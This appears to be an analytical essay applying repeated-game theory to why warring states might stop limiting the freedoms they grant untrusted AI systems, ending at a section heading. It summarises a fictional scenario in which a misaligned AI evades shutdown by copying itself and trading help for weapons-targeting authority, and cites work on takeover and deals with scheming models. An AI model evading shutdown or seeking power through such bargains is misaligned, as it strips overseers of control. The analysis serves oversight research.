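# How Existential Stakes and a Final Round Break Restraint Between Enemies, and What This Means for AI Oversight

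## Why warring rivals might limit what they offer an AI system

Enemies at war sometimes refrain from using an option that would help them now, on the understanding that the other side will refrain too. Limits on weapons and targets are familiar examples. The same logic could apply to artificial intelligence (AI), because a country at war might gain an edge by giving a capable AI system more freedom in return for its help. If both countries do this, the edge disappears and both have less control over their AI systems. Both may therefore gain from an understanding that neither will do it. But such an understanding depends on threats of future retaliation, and in a war one side may come to think that it has little future left to protect.

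Suppose two evenly matched states each have access to an untrusted AI system, meaning a capable system whose goals its users cannot confirm. Oversight is the human ability to see what the system does, correct it and shut it down. It takes time because people have to read logs, approve actions and refuse requests. A state can therefore get more help, or faster help, by conceding something to the system, such as less monitoring, more computing power or authority over weapons, even if the system asks for nothing. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that people and AI in general can bargain without negotiating openly, since it is enough that what one does affects the other.

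Suppose one state lets its AI system choose targets without waiting for an officer's approval. Its strikes become faster, and the enemy's simplest way to catch up is to drop the same approval step. Then the speed advantage is gone, no officer is checking targets on either side, and each state has the same reason as before to make another concession to its system. Both states risk more mistakes, and they are also less able to notice if their systems' goals differ from those of their users, at a time when they are busy fighting each other.

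*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar pressure among states in general. States that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, and this may threaten catastrophe even if the AI has the goals its makers intended. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), this can happen without any AI system plotting it. States already compete over AI research for economic and strategic gains, and they will see a greater need for the technology as it proves useful. Both arguments are based on incentives, and neither work measures how strong the pressure is in a war.

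A limit, agreed or tacit, on what rivals offer an AI system would stop the process at some point. An economist would recognise this as collusion. Firms that buy the same input can agree to hold down what they pay for it, although each could get more of the input by secretly offering more. Similarly, warring states give up oversight in return for the AI system's help, and the limit reduces how much they give up. Colluding firms cannot sue a partner who cheats, because courts do not enforce cartel agreements, and enemies at war have no court above them at all. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes people and AI in the same terms, as living in "a world of statelessness" without a third party to enforce good behaviour. So nobody enforces either the understanding between the enemies or the bargain that each might strike with its AI system.

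### The game in numbers

Game theorists study this kind of problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep it than if they both break it. In the illustrative table below, each cell lists one state's payoff, then its enemy's.

| | Enemy holds the cap | Enemy breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| State holds the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
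| State breaks the cap | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a war with a single round, both states would break the cap. Breaking it gives a state 5 instead of 3 if its enemy keeps the cap, and 1 instead of 0 if its enemy breaks it. Both states reason this way and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the cap.

Repetition can change the result. Suppose the same choice comes up every month, with no fixed end, and each side learns afterwards what the other did. Each could then follow a strategy called a grim trigger, holding the cap until the enemy breaks it once and making concessions in every round after that. The threat is believable because, if the enemy is going to break the cap every time, a side gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by holding it.

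Whether the threat deters depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff one round later. Call it δ. A payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 3δ today, and the same payoff a round later is worth 3δ². A state that always holds the cap therefore gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A state that breaks the cap gets 5 once, and then 1 in every later round:

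5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Holding the cap is at least as good as breaking it when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns this condition into 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which is the same as 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ. Hence

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is the extra payoff from breaking the cap while the enemy still holds it. The bottom is how far the breaker's payoff falls once the enemy responds. Breaking the cap gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round. At a discount factor of 0.5, those later losses are worth exactly 2 today (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on), which equals the gain. Holding is worth more at 0.6 (7.5 against 6.5), and breaking is worth more at 0.4 (about 5.7 against 5).

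The discount factor combines patience with the continuation probability, the chance that the contest goes on for another round with both sides still able to reward and punish. A government that values next month at 95% of this month, and sees a 90% chance of another round, has a discount factor of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. If the chance of another round drops to one half, the discount factor falls to 0.475 and the threat of punishment is no longer enough. The weight that later rewards and punishments carry in a present decision is usually called the shadow of the future.

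A high discount factor makes the cap possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to break the cap in every round, neither gains by keeping it alone, however patient they are. The threat of retaliation also depends on each side being able to see a breach. A new missile is hard to hide, but an army can change how closely it monitors its own software without anyone abroad knowing. If the enemy needs one extra round to notice, the side that broke the cap collects 5 twice, and the discount factor must be at least 0.71 for the cap to hold.

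The game may also not be a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff of 5 assumes that the military gain from a concession outweighs the added danger from the state's own AI system. A state that judged the danger great enough to bring the 5 below 3 would keep to the cap without being threatened, as long as it expected the enemy to do the same. The philosopher Simon Goldstein models limits on war this way in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* In his example of people fighting AI systems, each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited, and a side that turns to total war alone gets only 0.3. Each side still has to trust the other, because a side that holds back alone gets nothing.

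Goldstein borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that such limits settle on lines both sides recognise without discussion, such as a shoreline or the non-use of nuclear weapons. A cap on concessions would need a line of this kind. "No AI system fires weapons" could serve as one, but "not much less monitoring" is probably too vague.

The question has become practical in late 2026 because militaries use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems available, and developers report agents that worked around restrictions. RAND's *AI as Strategist* considers a future in which nations' AI models mostly play strategy games against other models, and cites evidence that people already leave tiring and uncertain thinking to AI.

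### What writers on AI have said

The formal result closest to a cap comes from Mohseni. In this model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed. Suppose the AI needs an input, such as labour or chips, that it can buy from any of several identical human groups. The groups then undercut one another until each gets only that guaranteed minimum, however much the AI needs the input. A coalition that jointly controls the input avoids this, because the AI cannot get it elsewhere.

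This supports the idea that rivals lose by bidding against each other, but Mohseni assumes the coalition exists, and for enemies at war the problem is keeping one together. The benefit also shrinks over time, because an AI that does not care about people will give up at most the share of its output that it would lose without them, and this share falls as it becomes independent. Competition among AI systems for human partners raises what people get, but only up to the same limit. Whoever controls the input has the leverage, so a cap on offers agreed between two powerful states might do little for anyone else.

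*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models how coalitions form in a contest between a movement to stop AI from replacing workers and those who want to deploy it without such limits. The two sides fight a series of battles, and a more divided side brings less strength to each one. Against a strong enough opponent, complete unity gives the best chance of winning. If the opponent is four times as strong as the movement and divided into ten parts, the model gives the movement a 60% chance of winning when united, 39% when split in two, and about 0.1% when split in five. Yet each member must make sacrifices for unity immediately and benefits only after a victory, so members who discount the future heavily stay apart. These members are not at war with one another, which suggests that enemies would find unity even harder.

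A state might hope to avoid the problem by giving the AI system more freedom now in return for a promise of good behaviour later. The difficulty is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one cannot trust the other to keep it. Goldstein expects such problems between people and AI because AI systems keep growing in power, and a party that becomes stronger can reopen the terms it agreed to earlier. Some bargains also shift power themselves. An AI system becomes weaker if it accepts an off-switch and stronger if people let it improve itself, so a compromise on either point changes the two sides' positions in later bargaining. Most wartime concessions are of this kind, since a system with more computing power and less monitoring is better placed to get more of both.

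Mohseni finds something similar in a two-period model. People who can halt the move to a more capable and independent AI will do so when they expect worse terms afterwards, even if some later division would have left both sides better off. A binding promise from the AI would prevent this loss. People are most likely to get an effective promise while they still have leverage, and a state that compensates the AI for help with oversight is using up that leverage.

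Some writers have imagined human factions accepting an AI's offer. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, suggested that an AI takeover might look more like "humans vs. humans-with-AI-advisers" than people against robots, with the advisers ending up as rulers. He drew on the Spanish conquest of Mexico, which depended on local allies whom the Spanish later betrayed, though he warned that he is not a historian.

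The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores the idea in a detailed fictional scenario. Agent-4, a misaligned AI that the United States has ordered its developer to shut down, spreads copies of itself and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It offers to help them catch up with the United States, and promises that they can watch everything it does and switch it off. The United States threatens any host country with trade restrictions, and offers a share of its own computing power to countries that accept inspections. Over a dozen countries refuse. They first give Agent-4 low-stakes tasks, but as war begins to seem almost certain, many put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. Sanctions fail in the story because these governments are more afraid of being left behind. The scenario is evidence only of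 what informed people find plausible. Kokotajlo, who helped shape it, thought its events were a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also propose restraint through threats. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the bid. Sabotage would stop the attempt, whereas a state following a grim trigger responds to a concession with concessions of its own. They also focus on one state dominating the others, and much less on what a state might offer an AI system for help.

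Most writing about making deals with AI systems is about developers and their own models, and Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* surveys this work. A developer that suspects a model of working against it might offer the model money or computing power in return for evidence of the misbehaviour. Stastny and colleagues (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, think such deals could work with misaligned systems too weak to take over, but probably not with stronger ones.

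It is unclear whether payment changes what a model does. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI developer Anthropic let an older model, Claude 3 Opus, object to tasks. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection directly to Fish did. If this holds for newer systems, warring states would have less reason to pay for cooperation, although they could still gain speed by dropping human checks.

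*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* likewise considers only deals that developers, safety researchers or independent funders could start. Little has been written directly about caps between enemies, so most of the evidence has to come from game theory, experiments, statistics on wars and the history of other limits that enemies kept or broke. If the argument is right, a cap that would otherwise hold should break if either side faces defeat, expects a last round or cares little about the future.

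## Theory: how a final round, likely defeat or impatience ends restraint

A cap on concessions can break down in several ways, each of which depends on different facts about the war. They are easy to confuse because a state that is losing may face all of them at once. Some also apply to states that are winning.

### A known last round

David Hume described a small version of the problem in the eighteenth century, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. Once the farmer whose corn ripens first has been helped, he will have no selfish reason to return the favour the next day. The other farmer foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose their harvests.

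Backward induction means reasoning from the last decision back to the first. Suppose two states with the same payoffs as before know that their war will end after twelve monthly rounds and that nothing they do to each other will matter afterward.

- In month 12 there is no later month in which to punish anyone, so both states break the cap, as they would in a war with a single round.
- In month 11 each state knows that both will break the cap next month, whatever happens now. Holding it earns no reward and breaking it brings no extra punishment, so both break it.
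- In month 10 the same is true of months 11 and 12, so both break it again. The argument repeats for every earlier month, back to the first.

Each state gets 1 a month, or 12 over the war. If both had held the cap throughout, each would have got 3 a month, or 36. Even a perfectly patient state, which values next month as much as this one, has nothing to gain by holding the cap.

If a state promises to hold the cap in month 12 as long as its enemy behaves well until then, the enemy has no reason to believe it, because keeping the promise would only hurt the state. Game theorists rule out such promises by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's from every point the game could reach. In a prisoner's dilemma of known length, the only such equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

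Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove a similar result for a game in which agents can give up some of their own payoff to help strangers. If the number of rounds is known, nobody helps, even when every agent can see what all the others have done. In theory, then, inspections alone would not preserve a cap with a known end date, although they could make a big difference in an open-ended war.

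The proof makes the strong assumption that each state is certain the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. It also assumes that both stay certain despite evidence to the contrary, so after ten months in which both sides kept to the cap, each must still expect the other to break it in the eleventh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a slight doubt about the other player's rationality can make it rational to cooperate. In practice, until the last few rounds, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games with no fixed end. A known end date is therefore a good reason to expect a cap to fail late in a war, but a weaker reason to expect it to fail from the start.

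Few wars have a last round fixed in advance, but exhaustion can create something close to one. Leventoğlu and Slantchev's *The Armed Peace* (2006) models war as a series of battles between two sides with limited resources. Before each battle, the sides can agree to divide their resources and the prize they are fighting over. Either side can then attack anyway, and a surprise attack is much more likely to destroy the enemy. Peace therefore depends on each side being able to inflict heavy losses on the other if it attacks.

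Suppose one side has only enough left for one more battle. In the model, peace is then impossible if the stronger side's chance of knocking out the weaker one in that battle, multiplied by everything that would be left afterwards, exceeds the battle's total cost. For example, with a 20% chance, 20 units left and a cost of 2, they fight because 4 exceeds 2. If the stakes and the chance of a sudden collapse are large enough, sides that expect to fight this battle will also fight the one before it, and so on back to the start of the war.

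The model is about peace rather than limits within a war, so it supports the argument about caps only by analogy. Wars also don't usually end in total exhaustion. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between 1816 and 1991, of which 67 ended short of total military victory. In other versions of their model, destruction makes peace possible because it leaves less to gain by fighting on.

### A shorter future

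Usually nobody knows which month of a war will be the last, so the states can only estimate the chance of another month. The discount factor is a single number that reflects both this uncertainty and impatience, as in Crosetto's *repeated games*.

The table below shows how a falling chance of another round affects a state that values next month at 95% of this month. The last two columns give the total value today of holding the cap forever and of breaking it now, against an enemy that follows a grim trigger.

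| Continuation probability | Discount factor | Value of holding | Value of breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 20.7 | 10.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.665 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The cap needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, so this state stops keeping to it when the continuation probability falls below 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. According to the textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, if another round follows with probability p, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − p). At 0.9 the states can expect ten more months of war, counting the present one, and at 0.53 only about two. With these payoffs, a cap could therefore last until the war seemed nearly over.

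Restraint is less robust if breaches are hard to see. If the enemy needs an extra month to notice a breach, the threshold is 0.71, and this state stops holding the cap once the continuation probability falls below about 0.74, which means the war is expected to last less than about four more months.

Impatience has the same effect as a shorter war. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the cap fails if a government values next month at less than about 56% of this month. Such impatience would be extreme for a secure government, but not for a leader who expects a coup within weeks. People do seem to cooperate more when they expect a longer future. In an experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), *Facing the Grim Truth*, people who knew that their robot opponents followed a grim trigger cooperated more in the first round when the continuation probability was higher.

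These calculations assume that the chance of another round stays the same throughout the war. Suppose instead that it is 0.9 now, but both states know it will drop to 0.5 in June and stay there, because one side's fuel will run short. From June onwards the cap cannot hold. If both states expect to break it every month from then on, neither has a reason to keep it in May, and by backward induction the same is true of every earlier month. A predictable decline can therefore end restraint well before the decline begins.

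### One short horizon is enough

The two sides may discount the future differently. Course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, give a general version of the 0.5 threshold. Each player must meet this threshold separately, so meeting it on average is not enough.

Suppose the war has a 90% chance of continuing each month and both governments have a patience of 0.95, but the threat of a coup leaves one of them only a 50% chance of still being in power next month. That government's discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.43, so it gains by breaking the cap even if the secure government would hold to it. The secure government's discount factor is still 0.855, but it gets 5.9 in total if it holds to the cap alone for a month and then retaliates, and 6.9 if it breaks the cap at once, so it breaks the cap too.

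The secure government may even break the cap first. Suppose the danger of a coup begins next month. Both governments expect to break the cap from then on, so the secure one gets 5 this month by breaking it and 3 by keeping to it, and its later payoffs are the same either way. The side that breaks a limit first is therefore not always the desperate one. This makes historical cases harder to interpret, since a confident state may be acting on what it expects a weak one to do.

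Suspecting a breach weakens restraint less than being certain of one. Suppose the secure government thinks its enemy might break the cap this month, but will otherwise follow a grim trigger. Holding the cap lowers the government's payoff by 1 if the enemy breaks it, and raises it by about 9.8 if the enemy does not. The government should therefore hold unless it thinks the chance of a breach is above 91%.

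This tolerance depends on how much a state would lose by holding alone for a month. If the payoff for holding alone is −10 instead of 0, the limit falls from 91% to 47%. The minimum discount factor stays at 0.5 because the grim trigger calculation does not use that payoff. Two caps can therefore look equally stable by the usual formula but tolerate very different levels of distrust. A state that fears losing the war if it holds alone for a month will need much more reassurance.

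### An unusually large prize

Restraint can also fail when the future is long and both sides are patient. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) studied firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement and found that cheating is often most tempting when demand is strong. The full model appears in an earlier working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984).

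In the model, several firms sell the same product. At the start of each period they learn how strong demand is, and then they all set their prices at once. Suppose there are N firms and each earns a profit of Π when they all charge the monopoly price. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns about NΠ, so it gains (N − 1)Π by cheating. The others then cut their prices to cost for ever, and the cheat loses its future share of the collusive profits. If K is the value today of that loss, the monopoly price survives only while

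(N − 1)Π ≤ K.

The left side rises with demand because a boom makes the whole market more valuable. The right side stays the same because the model assumes that demand in one period does not affect demand in the next. In a strong enough boom, the gain from cheating therefore exceeds the punishment. The problem gets worse with more firms, and also with a lower discount factor, because K is then smaller.

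The same test applies to the cap. At a discount factor of 0.855, a state that breaks the cap in an ordinary month gains 2 but loses 2 in every later month, and those losses are worth 11.8 today. If every payoff in one month were six times as large, perhaps because a single offensive could settle control of a capital, the gain would be 12, slightly more than the later losses. At a discount factor of 0.6, the later losses are worth only 3, so a month with payoffs one and a half times as large as usual would be enough to tempt a state to break the cap.

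In the main version of the model, collusion survives a boom because the firms lower their price just enough to make cheating unprofitable, and no punishment ever takes place. Collusion disappears entirely in a boom only if the firms must choose between the monopoly price and the competitive one. They then earn less in the strongest periods, which makes the threatened punishment smaller, so collusion fails in more periods than in the main version.

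This is a problem for a cap on concessions. Both sides can easily recognise a rule such as "no AI system fires weapons", but they cannot relax it gradually as the stakes rise. They could do so with a limit on computing power, although each side would find it harder to check the other's compliance.

The evidence from markets is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars at times of high demand among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s. They also found that cement prices tended to fall in booms. But *Country Cartels* (Bernhardt and Rastad, 2014) cites a survey in which most of the 113 experts thought price wars more likely when demand is low. The two largest production wars within OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, came in 1986 and 1997, when demand was extremely low.

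Bernhardt and Rastad explain this by treating cartel members as countries whose citizens depend on the income. If a member has fixed costs to cover and values an extra dollar more when it is poor, both booms and slumps can tempt it to cheat. Cheating brings in more dollars in a boom, but in a slump each dollar is worth much more to a member that can barely cover its costs. In their illustrative example, the temptation to cheat is 0.069 when demand is 1, 0.036 when it is 1.5 and 0.067 when it is 6, so collusion is safest between the extremes. They also mention research showing that the airlines that started price wars were the financially troubled ones.

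High stakes can even strengthen restraint. *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) shows that firms can sustain higher prices in booms if fast growth now makes fast growth later more likely, because cheating then puts larger future profits at risk. In a war, a lasting rise in the stakes might therefore do little to weaken a cap. A brief opportunity, such as a gap in the enemy's air defences that will close within weeks, is more likely to break it.

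### Leaders whom defeat would ruin

This section has so far treated each state as a single decision-maker. But a leader makes the decisions, and a leader's interests can differ from the country's. After losing a war, a country may have decades ahead of it while its leader faces removal, prison or death. The threat of retaliation next year does not deter a leader who expects to be gone by then. For such a leader, the best option can be a risky course that will probably make things worse, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection.

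*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) traces the problem to citizens' limited information. Citizens know much less than their leader about a foreign conflict and cannot tell whether starting a war was sensible, so they judge the leader by how it turned out. Removing leaders who fail discourages reckless wars, but it may also lead a leader to continue a losing war that well-informed citizens would stop, because stopping would mean losing office.

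In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) distinguishes three outcomes for a leader after a defeat: staying in power, losing it, or losing it and also suffering exile, imprisonment or death. Goemans argues that only leaders of mixed regimes, where several groups compete for power but much of the population has no access to it, are likely to suffer the worst outcome after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one. These leaders have little reason to accept a moderate defeat, because a disastrous one would hardly be worse for them.

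Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that this can happen even when everyone has the same information. In their model, leaders care only about staying in office, which requires support from more than half of a group of backers. The war's outcome is a number between 0 and 1, which in the simplest case equals the chance that any one backer supports the leader. A small change in the outcome affects the leader's chance of staying in office most when the majority is in doubt.

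Suppose there are 200 backers and the war is heading for an outcome of 0.45. Their formula then gives the leader about a 24% chance of staying in office. A risky strategy that ends at either 0.35 or 0.55, with equal chances, has the same average outcome but raises the leader's chance of staying in office to about 39%. For a leader heading for 0.55, the same kind of gamble lowers that chance from 76% to 61%. The leader who is behind therefore takes risks that the other would refuse, even though neither likes risk for its own sake.

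Better public information about the war would reduce the problem if it came only from citizens' ignorance, as in Downs and Rocke's account, but not in Goemans and Fey's model. There, the leader's backers would be better off if they could promise not to remove a leader who started from a bad position, but once the bad result arrives they have no reason to keep that promise.

Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. Germany's leaders expected to lose if the war went on. They had refused political reform at home and feared revolution if peace brought no gains to reward the population. Britain's terms included an end to the power of the Prussian military caste. The German leaders chose submarine warfare knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. The case fits the model well, but Goemans and Fey present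 it as an illustration. They say a statistical test would be difficult because it would need detailed information about what leaders expected and wanted.

### A losing faction's choice in numbers

Suppose, for example, that a faction is losing a war and could break the cap to get help from an untrusted AI system. The faction values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and an AI catastrophe at −20. The help carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, it raises the faction's chance of victory from 10% to 40%.

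Holding the cap is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10.

Breaking it is worth 0.7 × (0.4 × 100) + 0.3 × (−20) = 28 − 6 = 22.

The losing faction breaks the cap. A faction in an even war, with the same values and the same AI system, would raise its chance of victory from 50% to 60% by breaking it. For this faction, holding is worth 50 and breaking is worth 0.7 × 60 − 6 = 36. It holds the cap even without a threat of retaliation, because it has more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from the AI's help than the losing faction does.

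The result for the losing faction is sensitive to the numbers. Each row below changes only one of them.

| Change for the losing faction | Holding | Breaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 22 |
| Defeat is worth 50 | 55 | 43 |
| Catastrophe is worth −80 | 10 | 4 |
| Risk of catastrophe is 60% | 10 | 4 |
| Help raises the chance of victory only to 20% | 10 | 8 |

The faction keeps the cap instead if defeat is worth more than 25, a catastrophe is worse than −60, or the risk of a catastrophe is above 50%. A faction that is behind therefore breaks the cap only if defeat is nearly as bad as a catastrophe or the help is very effective.

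The result in the last row depends on the assumption that AI help adds 30 percentage points to the losing faction's chances and only 10 to the even faction's. If it added 10 to both, the losing faction would keep to the cap. If it added 30 to both, the even faction would be indifferent, with 50 either way. AI help might be worth more to a losing side, which has more room to improve its chances. But that side may also have fewer chips and less electricity to run the system, which would make the help worth less.

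Breaking restraint is more attractive when defeat would ruin the faction's leader personally. Suppose defeat would be as bad for the leader as an AI catastrophe, so that both are worth −20. Holding is then worth −8 and breaking is worth 13.6, so the advantage of breaking grows from 12 to 21.6.

Impatience matters too, because defeat may come within weeks and an AI catastrophe years later. The threshold of −60 is a present value. For a leader who discounts the future by 10% a year, a catastrophe ten years away would have to be worth about −172 at the time it occurred to reach that threshold. A leader can therefore believe that an AI system is extremely dangerous and still accept its help if the danger seems far enough away.

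The prospect of an enemy response could deter the gamble. If the enemy can get similar help in time, and this brings the losing faction's chance of victory back down to 10%, breaking the cap is worth only 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1. The losing faction should hold the cap if it thinks the chance of such a response is above about 57%. Breaking the cap is tempting only if it gives the faction a head start, so the enemy's ability to detect a breach and respond quickly matters even in the last battle of a war.

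The winning side could also make defeat less frightening. Suppose it has a 90% chance of victory while both sides keep to the cap, and a catastrophe would be worth −20 to it as well. If the losing side breaks the cap, the winning side's expected value falls from 90 to 0.7 × 60 − 6 = 36. It could instead offer surrender terms that make defeat worth slightly more than 25 to the losing side, which would then keep to the cap. Even if each point given to the losing side reduced the value of the winning side's victory by one point, the winning side would still expect about 67.

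In Goemans and Fey's model, the winning side makes such an offer only when the war's outcome matters more to its own backers than to the loser's. In their account of 1916, British leaders knew about the submarine threat but still demanded terms they expected Germany to reject. A losing leader would also have to believe the offer, and would have little power to enforce it after surrendering.

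## Theory: how restraint can survive a known end

The proof that a cap on concessions unravels from its last month assumes that each state is certain the other is rational, and that nothing after the war depends on what they did during it. When theorists relaxed these assumptions, they found that selfish players can cooperate for most of a long game, and sometimes until its end.

### A small doubt about the enemy

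In the main model of *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. A state might believe something similar about an enemy whose leader has staked a career on refusing to give AI systems more freedom.

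A simplified version with the earlier payoffs shows how little doubt is needed. Suppose a war has n months left and a state thinks there is a probability q that its enemy is committed to a grim trigger. Assume the worst case, in which an uncommitted enemy breaks the cap this month and every month afterwards.

- If the enemy is committed, holding the cap until the last month and then breaking it earns the state 2(n − 1) more than breaking it now.
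- If the enemy is uncommitted, holding the cap this month costs the state 1.

Holding is better when 2(n − 1)q is greater than 1 − q, which simplifies to q > 1/(2n − 1).

| Months left | Chance of a committed enemy above which holding pays |
|---|---|
| 12 | 4% |
| 6 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 1 | Holding never pays |

An uncommitted enemy then has a reason to imitate a committed one. If it breaks the cap early, it reveals that it is uncommitted and gets 5 once, then 1 a month. If it holds, the state keeps holding too, and the enemy gets 3 a month and can still break the cap near the end. Since both kinds of enemy hold the cap early in the war, the state remains unsure which kind it faces.

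Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the initial doubt but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here, the uncommitted player is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain. If q is 10%, that is 62 rounds. With monthly rounds, the guarantee excludes the last 62 months, so it is useless in a one-year war. It would exclude only the last two months if the states could observe and answer each other daily. Kreps and colleagues describe their limits as loose, so the true figure may be much smaller.

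Even a committed enemy cannot punish a breach after the last round, so restraint can still break down in that round. But late betrayal need not make earlier cooperation a mistake. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (Ismail, 2023) uses these same payoffs and points out that two players who follow tit-for-tat for 99 rounds have already earned 297 each, whereas defecting in all 100 rounds would have earned them 100 each. In a twelve-month war, a state betrayed only in the last month would end with 33 instead of 12. This comparison assumes that every month matters equally, which may not be true for a state that loses its capital in the last month.

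Restraint can survive even when a player only pretends to be unsure whether its opponent is committed to tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which player A knows that player B is not committed, but B isn't sure that A knows. B keeps pretending to be committed, and A acts as if deceived, because both benefit.

The subject of the doubt matters more. In a war involving AI, a state may suspect that the enemy's government fears its own AI system and would rather hold the cap as long as the other side does. Kreps and colleagues study this kind of doubt in a second model. Cooperation can then last until the final few rounds, but only if each player has this doubt about the other, and even then it isn't guaranteed. If everyone knows that one state would prefer to break the cap, everyone expects it to in the last month. A fearful enemy will then break the cap that month too, since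 holding it alone is worse, and restraint unravels as before. A government that publicly dismisses the dangers of AI could therefore lose the benefit of its enemy's caution.

Uncertainty about the length of the war can also help. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible when the number of rounds falls even slightly short of common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows the number, knows that the others know it, and so on. It would fall short in almost any war. But the result concerns Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and these can depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

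Reputations are harder to keep when actions are hard to see. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows that when players observe each other's actions imperfectly, a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. A reputation might still last through a short war. It would protect a ban on AI systems firing weapons better than a rule about how closely an army watches its own software, because an enemy could more easily see a violation of the ban.

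Some strategies can also revive cooperation after a bad start. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. "Convincers" cooperated in the first two rounds whatever their opponents did, while "Followers" defected first but switched if the opponent cooperated. With both present, some populations kept cycling rather than settling into constant defection. A state that tried to restart a broken cap this way would have to hold it alone for at least a month. Doing so lowers its payoff by only 1 in the table, but the loss in a war could be much greater.

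### More than one possible ending

Backward induction leads to defection in the prisoner's dilemma because the last round has only one equilibrium. When the last round has several equilibria, the players can choose between them according to what happened earlier. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, the players' average payoffs in a long enough game can come close to any feasible combination that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

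The table below uses the payoffs from a two-round example in the textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, with the options relabeled to fit the cap. "Settling" stands for any arrangement that works only if both states join it.

| | Enemy breaks the cap | Enemy holds the cap | Enemy settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| State breaks the cap | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| State holds the cap | 0, 5 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| State settles | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

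In a single round, both states breaking the cap is an equilibrium, and so is both settling, because neither state gains by changing its choice alone. Both holding the cap is not an equilibrium, because either state could get 5 instead of 4 by breaking it. Suppose the states plan to hold the cap in the first round and settle in the second, but to break the cap in the second round if either broke it in the first. A state that follows the plan gets 4 + 3 = 7, while a state that breaks the cap at once gets 5 + 1 = 6, so the cap survives the first round even though both know the second is the last. If the states discount the future, the plan holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.5.

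The states still cannot hold the cap in the last round, when they must either reach a settlement or break the cap. This kind of restraint therefore needs something valuable after the cap stops mattering, such as a peace with trade and shared reconstruction.

The states may also be unwilling to carry out the punishment. After a breach in the first round, each state would get 3 by settling but only 1 by punishing. If they agree to forget the breach, the state that broke the cap gets 5 + 3 = 8, so the threat would not deter it. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, found that when players can renegotiate like this, the range of equilibrium outcomes is much narrower than in their earlier theorem. A cap would be safer if the punishment were a peace that favoured the injured side, such as one with compensation, because that side would then have no reason to forgive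 the breach.

### A deposit lost on breach

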